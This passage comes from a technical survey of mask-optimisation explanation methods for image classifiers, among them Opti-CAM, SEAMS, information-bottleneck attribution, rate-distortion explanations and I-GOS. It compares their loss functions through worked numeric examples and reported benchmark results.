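2. Enlarge S to the size of the image.
3. Rescale it to run from 0 to 1: m = (S − min S) / (max S − min S)
4. Multiply it with the image: x′ = m · x
5. Compute the target logit on x′ and adjust u to raise it.

The softmax in the first line runs over channels, not classes, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Multiplying the image by the mask is the same as using a fill of zeros. Zero is black, or the average colour if the classifier's preprocessing subtracts that colour from every pixel.

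Score-CAM, an earlier variant of CAM, also uses softmax weights. It masks the image with each feature map in turn and gives more weight to maps whose masked images have higher class scores. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust all the weights together, so they can find a combination of maps that raises the class score even if no single map raises it much on its own.

A small case shows what the weights can do. Take two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid, with a semicolon between the rows: A₁ = (4, 0; 0, 0) and A₂ = (0, 2; 2, 0). Leaving out the enlargement, three choices of weights give these masks:

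| Weights | Blend S | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | (2, 1; 1, 0) | (1, 0.5; 0.5, 0) |
| 0.2, 0.8 | (0.8, 1.6; 1.6, 0) | (0.5, 1; 1, 0) |
| 1/3, 2/3 | (1.33, 1.33; 1.33, 0) | (1, 1; 1, 0) |

The bottom-right cell is hidden in every row. Neither map responds there, so no other weights would reveal it, even if it contained the best evidence in the picture. The top-right and bottom-left cells always have the same value, so the fit can't show one without the other.

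Real networks have hundreds or thousands of maps, which allow far more blends, but the blends remain coarse. On a 7 × 7 grid, each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in a 224-pixel image, which rules out fine pixel patterns. In *Visual interpretability*, Sicre (2023) likens mask fitting to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to change a classifier's output. Sicre, a co-author of Opti-CAM, lists the need for regularisation as a drawback of fitting the mask directly. Opti-CAM has no smoothness term because the coarse maps already provide much of the smoothing.

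Positive weights also rule out subtracting a channel. Suppose one channel responds equally to a dog and a cat, and another responds only to the cat. Their values for dog, cat and background are (4, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 0). Subtracting the second from the first would isolate the dog, which an ordinary CAM can do with a negative weight. In Opti-CAM, weights of w and 1 − w give the blend (4w, 4, 0) and the mask (w, 1, 0). The cat stays fully visible for any w, even if the cat lowers the dog logit.

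The loss does not penalise area. If the three cells that respond in the small case all contain evidence for the class, the fit moves towards the last row of the table, which shows all three in full. Showing a cell that has no effect on the logit does not change the loss, so the cell's visibility depends on which maps respond there. A large bright area in an Opti-CAM map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier needs all of it. Opti-CAM is not limited to some of the patches, as extremal perturbations are when the fixed area is small.

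Opti-CAM is much faster. Torres Figueroa reports these times per image for two vision transformers:

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 s | 0.11 s |
| Opti-CAM | 16.05 s | 15.17 s |
| Score-CAM | 23.69 s | 22.47 s |
| Extremal perturbations | 133.52 s | 129.12 s |

Opti-CAM is probably faster than extremal perturbations mostly because it takes fewer steps. A third-party version of Opti-CAM, Euranova's *muppet.explainers.opti cam*, takes 100 steps by default, while Facebook's code for extremal perturbations takes 800. Grad-CAM is still about a hundred times faster than Opti-CAM because it gets its channel weights from a single backward pass.

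### Paying for information instead of area

Information-bottleneck attribution puts the mask inside the classifier. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, apply the composite formula to the activations of a middle layer, with random noise as the fill:

r′ = m · r + (1 − m) · noise

Here r is one activation, the value of one channel at one position, and m is its mask value. The noise has the mean μ and standard deviation σ that this feature usually has, so even a fully hidden activation stays within a range that the later layers can handle. The loss is

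L = −log p + β · information

The first term is cross-entropy, so this is a raising objective. The second term measures how far the distribution of r′ is from pure noise, using KL divergence. For a single activation, the formula works out to

information = ½ [m²t² + (1 − m)² − 1] − ln(1 − m)

where t = (r − μ)/σ is the number of standard deviations between the activation and its usual value. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits:

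| Mask value | Average activation (t = 0) | Unusual activation (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.94 bits |

This penalty is larger for a patch with unusual activations than for one of equal size with average activations, whereas an area penalty would be the same for both. It still depends on size, because it sums the bits over all positions and channels. It also grows without limit as m approaches 1, so the fit never shows an activation completely free of noise.

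Schulz and colleagues start with nearly everything visible, at m = 0.993, and take 10 gradient steps. Each step uses 10 copies of the image with different noise, so one map takes 100 runs of the classifier. To draw the map, they add up the bits over the channels at each position and enlarge the result. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces reached about 3 bits per pixel, while a tree had almost none.

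After the fit, the target probability is usually close to 1. Schulz and colleagues take this as a sign that the fit removed only evidence against the class. This inference seems too strong, because removing some of the evidence for a class barely changes a probability that is already near 1. They acknowledge that the method may discard class evidence when an image contains several objects of the same kind.

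The result also depends on β, so including a term that raises the target score doesn't guarantee a high score. Schulz and colleagues express β relative to k, the number of activations in the layer, and settled on 10/k for most purposes. At 1000/k or more, the penalty on information is so strong that the fit discards all of it, and the probability of the correct class falls to 0.

Penalizing bits of information has an advantage over penalizing area. The calculation can overestimate the information that gets through but can't underestimate it, so a region with zero bits was unnecessary for the output on the noisy features. As Schulz and colleagues note, the classifier may still use information from that region when there is no noise.

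### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mix the objectives more freely, and their names don't reliably show which one they use. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) gives the clearest recent example of raising the target score. It multiplies the image by a mask, a shape whose outline is a sum of waves, and adjusts the size and phase of each wave to maximise confidence in the true class while minimising the shape's area. With only a few waves, the outline can't break up into specks, so the shape partly replaces the roughness penalty used for pixel masks.

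Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, raise the class score on the visible part and lower it on the rest. Their method, MaRC, works on both text and images. With S for the class score and x″ for the composite with the mask reversed, the loss is

L = −S(x′) + S(x″) + α · (average mask value)² + smoothness terms

This is a raising objective combined with a deletion objective. The deletion part matters when evidence is redundant. With a single seal visible, the raising part may already be satisfied, but the other seals still give the hidden part a high score, so the fit has a reason to include them as well. (The version of the formula printed for images has the signs of the two scores reversed, apparently by mistake, since minimising it would lower the score of the visible part.)

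The squared area penalty rises faster as more of the image becomes visible. When 10% of the image is visible, showing a little more adds 2α × 0.1 per unit of area, and at 50% it adds five times as much. MaRC also averages the scores over several fills, which helps when a grey wall matches a grey fill, because the wall will differ from another fill.

Brinner and Zarrieß compare two choices for S. One is the logarithm of the softmax probability. The other is the logarithm of the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which depends only on the target logit z. Suppose a patch of fur adds 2 to the logits for both "dog" and "wolf", and every other class has negligible probability. Showing the fur leaves the softmax probability of "dog" unchanged, because the difference between the two logits stays the same. But it raises the sigmoid, from 0.5 to 0.88 if the dog logit was 0 without the fur. A map fitted with the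 softmax can therefore leave out features that the target shares with similar classes.

Their example with a vision transformer fits this explanation. With softmax, the mask kept only an animal's head and tail. With a mixture of 90% sigmoid and 10% softmax, it kept all the parts that indicated the class. Both versions raise the target score, but they would give readers very different ideas of what the classifier recognises. This is only one image, but the mathematics is a good reason to expect the same elsewhere.

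On 500 ImageNet images, Brinner and Zarrieß kept the top-ranked 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of each image and averaged the loss in class probability. The average loss for a ResNet-101 was 0.196 with MaRC and 0.197 with Grad-CAM. For the vision transformer, it was 0.139 with MaRC and 0.161 with Grad-CAM. Each MaRC map took about a minute to compute, and the extra computation improved the result very little for the ResNet and somewhat more for the transformer.

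*Extremal Contours* sounds like a direct successor to extremal perturbations, but it has a different objective. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, fit a smooth closed outline around a movable centre. Their loss compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the network summarises an image before classifying it:

L = −cos(e_kept, e_original) + cos(e_rest, e_original) + area and shape terms

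The cosine has a maximum of 1 and measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The kept region therefore scores best when its embedding points the same way as the original. This is a preserving objective with a deletion term. The loss doesn't include a class, so a user can't request separate maps for "dog" and "cat" in the same photograph.

Karimzadeh and colleagues adjust the area weight during the fit. The weight is 1 when the kept region's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original embedding, and it rises to a maximum of 5 at a similarity of 0.8. The fit therefore penalizes the outline's area more heavily once the kept region preserves most of the embedding, so the user doesn't have to choose a fixed weight or area.

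In *FAME* (short for Feature Activation Map Explanation), Zhang and Günther (2026) change the pixels of the intact image directly, without fitting a mask, to lower the target logit. Each step divides the gradient by its largest absolute value and subtracts 1/255 of the result from the image, so the most sensitive pixel changes by 1/255 and the others by less. After 500 steps, the map is the absolute difference between the changed image and the original, converted to greyscale and blurred.

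FAME's objective resembles deletion, since both lower the class score. But FAME can add patterns that were never in the picture, while a deletion mask can only replace parts of the picture with the fill. FAME reuses an adversarial attack that Günther had earlier helped to develop. Bright areas in its map show where small changes lower the score most effectively, which may not be where the evidence for the class is.

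Even so, FAME's maps did well on a removal test. When Zhang and Günther removed the top-ranked 10% of pixels, FAME scored 0.425 and the best CAM variant 0.267, where a higher score means a faster loss of performance. When they removed half of the pixels, three of the four CAM variants scored slightly higher than FAME. On a ResNet-50, FAME took about 9.6 seconds per image for 500 steps and 2.0 seconds for 100. They found that steps beyond 300 mainly added background to the map.

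Zhang and Günther also used FAME to question a step that Opti-CAM shares with other CAM methods, enlarging a feature map to the size of the image. This step relies on each cell reflecting the pixels directly beneath it. They took one cell at a time and changed the image until the activations in that cell approached zero. In deeper networks, the pixels that changed often lay far outside the matching patch. Some cells at the top of a face recognition network's feature map responded mainly to the centre of the face.

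Misaligned feature maps are a serious problem for an ordinary CAM, which attributes a cell's contribution to the patch beneath it without testing the patch. They are less of a problem for Opti-CAM, which runs the classifier on the masked image. If the masked image has a high dog logit, its visible pixels and fill produced that logit, whatever the feature maps were responding to. But misaligned maps limit the choice of masks, possibly leaving none that covers the right part of the image.

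## Preserving the original output

A preserving fit uses the classifier's output on the original image as its target. If the classifier gives the whole image a dog probability of 0.73, a composite that scores 0.99 is a worse match than one that scores 0.65. SEAMS is a good method to study in detail because its loss has only two terms, the squared change in the output and a penalty on area.

### From free numbers to a mask

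SEAMS first runs the classifier on the whole image and stores the output, y₀. Gradient descent could push mask values below 0 or above 1, so SEAMS doesn't adjust them directly. It adjusts one unrestricted number ℓ for each pixel, plus a budget α that lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.25. Each step converts these numbers into a mask:

1. Make every number positive with the softplus function, u = ln(1 + exp(ℓ)).
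2. Divide by the mean of u over all pixels.
3. Multiply by α.
4. Replace anything above 1 with 1.

Suppose a four-pixel image has a budget of 0.5 and softplus values of 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing by their mean, 2, gives 3, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and multiplying by the budget gives 1.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Clipping then lowers the 1.5 to 1, which reduces the average from 0.5 to 0.375. The budget is therefore an upper limit on the visible share of the image, and the loss penalizes the whole budget even when clipping leaves part of it unused.

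Dividing by the mean makes the pixels compete. If u grows at one pixel, the mean grows too, and every other pixel becomes a little less visible. The chain rule gives the slope for pixel j as

∂L/∂uⱼ = (α / mean(u)) · (Gⱼ − Ḡ)

Gⱼ is the slope of the output term with respect to the value of pixel j before clipping, and Ḡ is the average of these slopes, weighted by each pixel's share of the budget. A pixel gains visibility if it reduces the error more than average and loses visibility if it reduces the error less than average, even if showing it would still reduce the error slightly.

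Clipping caps the mask at 1 for the winning pixels. Once u exceeds 1 at pixel j, Gⱼ is zero because a larger u no longer changes the mask. As long as raising other pixels would still reduce the error, Ḡ is negative and the bracket is positive, so descent redistributes the excess to other pixels. Most pixels end up near 0 or 1, with a narrow border in between. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute their nearly black-and-white masks to this competition. It probably isn't the only cause, because a plain area penalty has a similar effect. In the four-region example, the best soft mask for the logit had only one partly visible region.

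### The composite, the loss and the run time

The composite has three ingredients:

x′ = m · x + d · distorted + (1 − m − d) · blurred, where d = min(1 − m, α)

SEAMS makes the distorted copy by rotating, swirling and recolouring the image and cutting holes in it. The copy is meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. But its share of a fully hidden pixel, α, shrinks during the fit. A fully hidden pixel is a quarter distorted copy at the start, but more than 98% blur at a budget of 1.7%, the average for class probabilities on the small vision transformer.

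SEAMS then crops, rotates, flips and recolours the composite at random before passing it to the classifier. The loss is

L = average of ‖output − y₀‖² + 2α

where the average runs over four composites. The stored output comes from the unaltered photograph, so even a fully visible image can have an error, because a random crop of it may score differently. A patch near the edge also falls outside some of the crops, which gives the fit some reason to prefer an equally good patch near the centre.

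The optimiser is Adam, which scales the step for each number according to the recent size of its gradients. The learning rate is 0.05 for the pixel numbers and 0.01 for the number that sets the budget. The default 2,000 steps take about 40 seconds per image on an RTX 5060 graphics card. The 500-step fits that take 49 seconds on an RTX 3080 use three separate masks per image and keep the median value at each pixel.

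Very short fits can't shrink the mask far. The budget α is the sigmoid of a number that Adam changes by at most roughly its learning rate per step. In 50 steps, α falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, and reaching 0.016 takes about 300 steps. A 50-step map may still rank the pixels well, but it doesn't show how little of the image would have been enough to preserve the output.

### How the original probability limits the mask

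The loss sets a ceiling on the best mask before the fit begins. Suppose the output is the probability of one class, p₀ on the whole image, and the blurred image alone gives that class almost no probability. As the budget approaches zero, the composite turns into the blurred image, the error approaches p₀², and the area charge disappears. A mask with budget α has a loss of at least 2α, whatever it shows. Since the best mask can't have a higher loss than an empty one,

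2α ≤ p₀², so α ≤ p₀²/2

| Original probability | Loss with everything hidden | Highest possible budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.47 | 0.221 | 0.110 |
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.405 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.490 |

If the blurred image gives the class a probability of q, the limit is about (p₀ − q)²/2. When the original probability p₀ is below 0.71, the starting budget of 0.25 exceeds this limit and must be reduced during fitting.

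The limit is often loose. Trędowicz and colleagues fitted two masks to a photograph of a sundae, which their classifier labelled "ice cream" with a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" with 0.44. The budgets were 0.016 and 0.014, well below the limits of 0.110 and 0.097.

This matters more for unlikely classes. When the original probability is 0.10, the best mask can show at most 0.5% of the image, or about 250 of 50,176 pixels. The loss itself leads to a nearly empty map for such a class, so the map is not evidence that the classifier used only a tiny part of the image.

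The same arithmetic applies to any remaining error. Removing an error of e removes a penalty of e², so it is worthwhile only if it uses less than e²/2 of extra budget. The best mask can therefore leave the probability 0.1 away from the original if closing the gap would take more than an extra 0.5% of the image.

SEAMS penalises overshooting the original probability as much as undershooting it, so the loss favours a region that leaves the classifier about as unsure as it was on the original image. For the ice cream, a composite that makes the classifier completely certain has an error of 0.53², or 0.28, which is more than the 0.22 for hiding everything. Trędowicz and colleagues describe a map of this kind as the smallest set of pixels sufficient for the model to recognise the class. That description doesn't fit the loss for any class with a probability below 0.5, because hiding everything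 then gives a lower loss than making the classifier completely certain.

### One penalty weight for different outputs

SEAMS can preserve other outputs, such as the image's embedding. The weight on the budget is 2 for every output and every network, so each additional 1% of the image adds 0.02 to the loss. Removing an error of 0.14 in a probability lowers the loss by the same amount. For an embedding, the reduction depends on whether the loss sums or averages the squared errors.

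Suppose that hiding the whole image changes each of the 384 numbers in its embedding by 0.1. The squared errors add up to 3.84 and average 0.01. The budget can't exceed half the loss of an empty mask, so using the average would limit the mask to 0.5% of the image, while using the sum would impose no limit.

The formula and pseudocode in the SEAMS paper both use a squared norm, which sums over the embedding's 384 numbers, and average only over the four composites. But the paper calls the error MSE (mean squared error), which would normally mean averaging over the 384 numbers too. The budgets suggest some averaging or rescaling. When Trędowicz and colleagues preserved the separate summaries of all 196 image patches, about 75,000 numbers, the average budget was 6.3%, compared with 8.6% for the single 384-number embedding. With a plain sum over 75,000 numbers, the area penalty would have been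 negligible, and the mask would probably have spread much further.

This makes budgets for different outputs harder to compare. The budget for the embedding was five times the 1.7% for a class probability, but part of that difference may come from the scale of the error rather than the number of pixels each output depends on. One remedy is to divide the squared error by its value for an empty mask. Hiding everything would then give an error of 1 for any output, and the limit on the budget would always be 0.5.

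### Staying above a threshold

An older definition of sufficiency has no penalty for overshooting. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for a minimal set of pixels S that reaches a threshold τ by itself:

f(x_S) ≥ τ

Each hidden pixel takes its average value over the dataset. The user chooses the threshold τ, which was a probability of 0.7 in the tests on handwritten digits. The original score must also reach τ but is not otherwise used. If the average image's score already reaches τ, the method returns nothing, because no particular part of the picture is responsible for the decision.

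The search starts with the whole image and, without using gradients, tries hiding each remaining pixel in turn. It hides the one whose absence leaves the highest score, and repeats this until nothing is visible. It continues even after the score drops below τ, because the score can rise again as more pixels are hidden. Then it brings the pixels back in reverse order and stops as soon as the score reaches τ. Hiding any single pixel of the resulting subset takes the score below τ, although a different, smaller subset may also reach τ.

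In the four-region example with τ = 0.7, the search hides the cat, then the grass, then the body. The remaining region, the face, gives a dog probability of 0.982, so it becomes the subset, although the original probability was only 0.731. The procedure often overshoots the original probability because every step keeps the score as high as possible and the threshold only determines the subset's size. In this respect, it resembles extremal perturbations more than SEAMS.

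The method then removes the subset from the image and searches again, as long as the rest still reaches τ. If something neutral replaces the cat, the method finds the face, then the body (0.881), then the grass (0.731), each sufficient alone. A single fitted mask can't provide this list of separate pieces of evidence. But with the cat in the picture, the search ends after the face, because the body, grass and cat together give "dog" a probability of 0.047. The method therefore never finds the body, even though it would be sufficient with the cat hidden.

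Carter and colleagues used the subsets to compare two digit classifiers of similar accuracy. For a "4", the convolutional network needed a few connected strokes, while a network without convolutions needed pixels spread over the whole digit. Subsets found for one network were usually insufficient for the other.

The drawback is the number of evaluations. One search over a 784-pixel digit takes 307,720, and one over a 224 × 224 photograph would take about 1.26 billion. SEAMS uses 8,000 passes through the network, though each includes a backward pass. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, note that methods of this type often have to shrink the input or concentrate on confident predictions to stay practical.

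Bassan and colleagues use an even weaker requirement, that the composite must have the same top class as the original. They distinguish three versions, in which this must hold for one fixed fill, for random fills with high probability, or for every small change to the hidden pixels. In all three, the score may rise freely, and it may fall as long as no other class overtakes it.

### Averaging over random fills

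Rate-distortion explanations penalise any departure from the original score, and they do so for a random fill. The loss in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* is

L = average of ½(z₀ − z)² + λ · (sum of the mask values)

with the average taken over fills drawn from a Gaussian distribution that has the mean and variance of the training images. (The framework allows any classifier score, but the experiments use the logit.) The first term splits into two parts:

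average of ½(z₀ − z)² = ½(z₀ − average z)² + ½ · variance of z

Suppose the original logit is 5. One mask gives 3 with half of the fills and 7 with the other half. Its average is 5, but the variance is 4, so its distortion is 2. Another mask gives 4 with every fill, and its distortion is 0.5. Overshooting with one fill doesn't make up for undershooting with another. A raising objective averaged over the same fills would score the first mask higher, because its average logit is 5 and the second mask's is 4.

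Random fills also make the penalty for overshooting affect the best soft mask. The penalty has no effect with a single fill, because fading the mask can bring the score down to the original. With random fills, a mask that brings one composite's score down to 5 may leave another's at 3, so no amount of fading can match them all to the original. The same applies to SEAMS, which uses random distortions and crops.

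Estimating the average normally requires running the classifier on many random composites. The 2019 method avoids this by passing a mean and a variance through the network instead of individual images. It treats the activations at each layer as Gaussian and computes the mean and variance for the next layer, so one pass gives an approximate distortion. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask, starting from 0.2 at every pixel.

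The area weight, tuned on one image from each dataset, was 0.5 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for colour photographs. The budget is limited for the same reason as in SEAMS. With a weight of 0.5, if replacing the whole digit changes the logit by about 10, the mask values can add up to the equivalent of at most 100 of the 784 pixels. If the loss used a probability instead of the logit, the limit would be one pixel.

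For a handwritten 6, the mask highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes a 6 from a 0 or an 8. On 50 digits, restoring the mask's top-ranked pixels to a random image brought the logit back towards its original value faster than restoring those ranked highest by any competing method. On 50 photographs, it was faster only while few pixels were visible, as one would expect from a loss that favours small masks, which leave most pixels unranked.

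Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a sufficient region of nearly the smallest size for every network. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* proves this for random fills and binary inputs, and Bassan and colleagues extend it to continuous inputs and to a single fixed fill. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that the region is hard to find for a typical photograph. Still, a fit that aims for the smallest sufficient region may return a larger one.

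CartoonX, by Kolek and colleagues, uses the same loss but puts the mask on the image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels. These coefficients describe a picture as a sum of small patterns of different sizes at different positions. CartoonX keeps the ones that best reproduce the classifier's output, rather than those that best reproduce the picture, as an image compressor would. The result is a simplified picture with smooth areas and sharp edges. A wide, even sky takes few coefficients, so keeping it adds little to the penalty, although it would add a lot if the mask were on pixels.

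### Matching activations as well as the output

Two images can produce the same probability for different reasons. In the four-region example, a patch of grass gave the same dog probability as the whole photograph. To guard against such coincidences, *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) also compares the activations inside the network. Its loss sums the squared differences at five layers of a ResNet-18 and combines them with KL divergence, cross-entropy on the original top class, and penalties on area, roughness and grey mask values. Another cross-entropy term uses a random background to keep the region from depending on one particular fill.

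This method fits the weights of a small network that turns the image into a mask. It rounds the mask values to 0 or 1, and the gradient calculation skips the rounding because a step function has no useful slope.

The activation differences and the KL divergence penalise overshooting, but cross-entropy rewards it. With weights a for KL divergence and b for cross-entropy, and leaving aside a constant, the two add up to a single cross-entropy with a shifted target:

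target for the top class = (a · p₀ + b) / (a + b)

With equal weights and an original probability of 0.731, the two terms together reward raising the probability up to 0.866 and penalise raising it further. Adding a bonus for the target score to a squared preserving loss produces the same kind of upward shift. The random-background term pushes the probability further towards 1.

In one example, a mask showing about 5% of a dog photograph gave a higher confidence than the whole image. Suhail and colleagues attribute this to the missing background. The cross-entropy terms are another likely reason, because they reward higher confidence. It is also doubtful that the activations match closely when 95% of the image is black, because early layers respond mainly to nearby pixels. The area penalty, which Suhail and colleagues weighted heavily, must have outweighed much of the activation term. They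 present their results as individual pictures and do not measure how closely the activations or probabilities agree.

### Predicting the score of many composites

None of the methods above divides the score among the pixels. Kolek and colleagues stress that the values in a rate-distortion mask aren't contributions and don't add up to the output. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) fits a single image with a map whose values are supposed to add up over parts of the image as well as the whole.

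The classifier's response to a composite, r, is its class probability minus the probability for a black image. For a random mask m that shows some patches and blacks out the rest, the sum of the map a over the visible pixels should equal r. The main term of the loss is the squared gap, divided by the number of visible pixels and averaged over many masks:

average of (r − Σ a(u)m(u))² / (2 · number of visible pixels)

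If a mask shows two pixels whose map values add up to 0.2 and the response is 0.8, gradient descent raises both values equally, by 0.3 each at a learning rate of 1. Masks that show only one of the two pixels indicate which value should increase. Two further terms favour small values and a smooth map.

The supplement to *Soft Local Completeness* specifies 1,000 random masks per image and 500 Adam steps. The classifier scores each mask once, before the fit begins. The fit does not need a gradient through the classifier, so the method works with any service that returns probabilities.

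The loss penalises predictions that are too high or too low, but it doesn't penalise composites for scoring above the original image. If hiding the cat raises the probability of "dog", the map can predict that rise by giving the cat a negative value. For the dog logit in the four-region example, the values 4, 2, 1 and −2 would predict the scores of all sixteen composites exactly, including those above the original 5. Real classifiers aren't additive, so some gap between predicted and actual scores always remains. The map also doesn't specify a sufficient region. To find one, the user has to reveal pixels in order of their values until the classifier's output is close enough to the original.

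## Deleting evidence, and keeping and deleting together

A deletion fit looks for the smallest part of the image that, when hidden, makes the target score drop sharply. The hidden region is the one it selects, so its maps usually show 1 − m, which is brightest where the mask m hides the most.

### Fong and Vedaldi's deletion method

Fong and Vedaldi minimise

L = p(x′) + λ₁ Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ Σ|∇m|³

where p is the target's softmax probability on the composite. The area cost counts hidden cells instead of visible ones, and the roughness term cubes the differences between neighbouring cells. The fill is blur, and a partly hidden pixel gets a weaker blur.

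With λ₁ = 0.0001 and 784 cells, hiding the whole image adds only 0.078 to the loss. This is small compared with an original probability of 0.9, so for such a photograph the area penalty mainly determines which cells are worth adding to the mask at the end. If the original probability is 0.01, the best mask can't hide more than 100 cells, because the area penalty would exceed the largest possible drop in probability.

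In *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, Fong and Vedaldi report trying random and uniform initial masks before settling on a centred disc just large enough to suppress the score. The program tries radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5 and softens the edge of the chosen disc. The area penalty can then restore parts of the image that aren't needed for the classification. Starting with a disc probably helps because the gradient of a probability close to 1 is almost zero, so a fit that starts with everything visible would barely change the mask.

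The same supplement compares deletion with what Fong and Vedaldi call the preservation game, which minimises λ₁ Σm − p(x′) plus a roughness term. Despite its name, this objective rewards raising the target score, because the formula doesn't include the original probability. Fong and Vedaldi judged the deletion maps better in about a dozen example pictures. They explain that an image always has some evidence to delete, whereas a mask may be unable to amplify weak evidence without introducing artefacts.

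Deletion can reveal surprising associations. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the fitted mask hid a spoon, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some of the ImageNet pictures for this class, and spoons seemed more common than jars. They describe the spoon, and the face of a Pekinese in another picture, as "minimally sufficient parts". But a deletion fit shows only that the rest of the picture is not enough for the class, and a separate test is needed to show whether the spoon alone would be enough.

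### When deleting and raising agree

Suppose each region i adds a fixed amount wᵢ to the score, and selecting a region costs c. Leaving out constants, both losses are then

−Σ(wᵢ − c), summed over the selected regions

Raising the target score and deleting evidence both select exactly the regions with wᵢ > c, although raising shows the selected regions and deletion hides them. For the dog and cat photograph with c = 0.5, both select the face, body and grass.

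The raising and deletion maps can differ when the evidence is redundant. In a photograph of two dogs, for example, the dog logit might be 5 whether one or both are visible. With a penalty of c for each dog selected, raising keeps one dog if c is below 5, since the second would add to the penalty without raising the score. Deletion has to hide both dogs to lower the score. This lowers it by 5 and incurs a penalty of 2c, so deletion hides them only if c is below 2.5. When c is 3, the raising map shows one dog and the deletion map is blank.

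Softmax can create the same situation even when patches contribute additively to the logits. Suppose two patches each add 4 to the target logit, and the only other class has a logit of 0. One patch gives a probability of 0.982, and both give 0.9997. With a penalty of 0.02 per patch kept or hidden, maximizing the probability keeps only one patch, while minimizing it hides both.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for redundancy in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original probability. Their widest search found two or more non-overlapping sets in about 18% of the images, but it can miss sets, so the true share may be higher. The paper's percentages imply an average of about 1.2 non-overlapping sets per image, but another of its tables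 gives 1.87, so the figure is uncertain. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from Oregon State University, says the team noticed images with this redundancy while developing methods for fitting masks.

The frequency probably depends on the network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, call a network disjunctive if any of several small sets of patches is enough for a confident prediction. They call it compositional if its confidence builds up from many parts and falls only gradually as parts disappear. On 5,000 images, a ResNet-50 with modern training had 11.0 sufficient sets per image, averaging 5.9 patches each. Swin-T, a transformer, had 8.9 sets averaging 8.0 patches. Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from these sets and counted the smaller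 subsets that kept at least half of the original probability. They found about 7,300 per image for Swin-T and about 570 for the ResNet.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the networks normalise their activations, and say that batch normalisation makes a network less compositional. Gradual build-up is closer to the additive case, so deletion and raising should agree more often on Swin-T than on the ResNet, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this directly.

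### I-GOS: looking beyond the local gradient

Redundancy also makes deletion hard to optimise. Suppose both patches in the two-patch example start fully visible. The slope of the probability with respect to one patch's mask value is 4 × 0.9997 × 0.0003, or about 0.001. Hiding part of a patch therefore lowers the probability more slowly than it raises the area cost, which has a slope of 0.02. Gradient descent never leaves the starting point, where the loss is 0.9997, although hiding both patches would reduce the loss to 0.54.

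I-GOS, which Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, introduced, addresses this problem of local optima. It replaces the slope of the class score with an average over a path:

(1/S) Σₛ ∂p(x′(s/S · m)) / ∂m, for s = 1 to S

S is usually 20. At s = S the composite uses the current mask, and at smaller s everything visible fades towards the blurred image. In the example, the averaged slope for each patch is 0.043. This exceeds the area penalty, so the fit starts to hide both patches and continues until they are gone.

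The path is a sensible choice because we already know which mask would be best if the only aim were a low class score. It would blur everything. The averaged gradient points roughly towards that mask, and the ordinary gradients of the area and roughness terms stop the fit from reaching it.

The same group pointed out in a later paper that averaging the gradients is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on the average score of all S composites. I-GOS therefore changes the objective as well as the path the optimization takes, since a region now also matters for its effect on the score when the rest of the image is faint.

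In practice it still did better on the original loss. At 28 × 28 cells on VGG19, a convolutional network, Qi and colleagues compared the final losses for three pairs of penalty weights:

| Area and roughness weights | Fong and Vedaldi's method | I-GOS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.2 | 0.335 | 0.224 |
| 0.1 and 2 | 0.486 | 0.374 |
| 1 and 20 | 0.679 | 0.610 |

I-GOS is also faster than the older method, although each step needs 20 gradients. It uses line search, which starts each step with a large move and shortens it until the loss falls far enough. I-GOS needed 13 steps on average and took 5.7 seconds per image on a ResNet-50, while the older method took 14.7 seconds for up to 500 steps.

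Qi and colleagues acknowledge that I-GOS too sometimes stops at a local optimum. They also found that fitted masks usually work badly when the classifier is wrong or the original probability is below 0.01. The low-probability failures are unsurprising for deletion, because there is little score to remove.

### iGOS++: keeping and deleting at once

Deletion has a weakness when a classifier needs several parts together. Khorram, Lawson and Li (2021) show this in *iGOS++* with a tiger beetle, which has long, thin legs. I-GOS could destroy the classification by hiding scattered pixels that broke up the legs, but those pixels alone are no use for recognising a beetle.

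A simple version has two parts, and the score is 5 if both are visible and 0 otherwise. Deletion needs to hide only one of them, while raising has to keep both. This is the reverse of the two dogs. A simple combined objective, similar to MaRC's, is

L = z(rest) − z(selected) + c · (number of parts selected)

With a cost of 1 per part, the three objectives select:

| Objective | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
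|---|---|---|
| Raising | one part | both parts |
| Deletion | both parts | one part |
| Combined | both parts | both parts |

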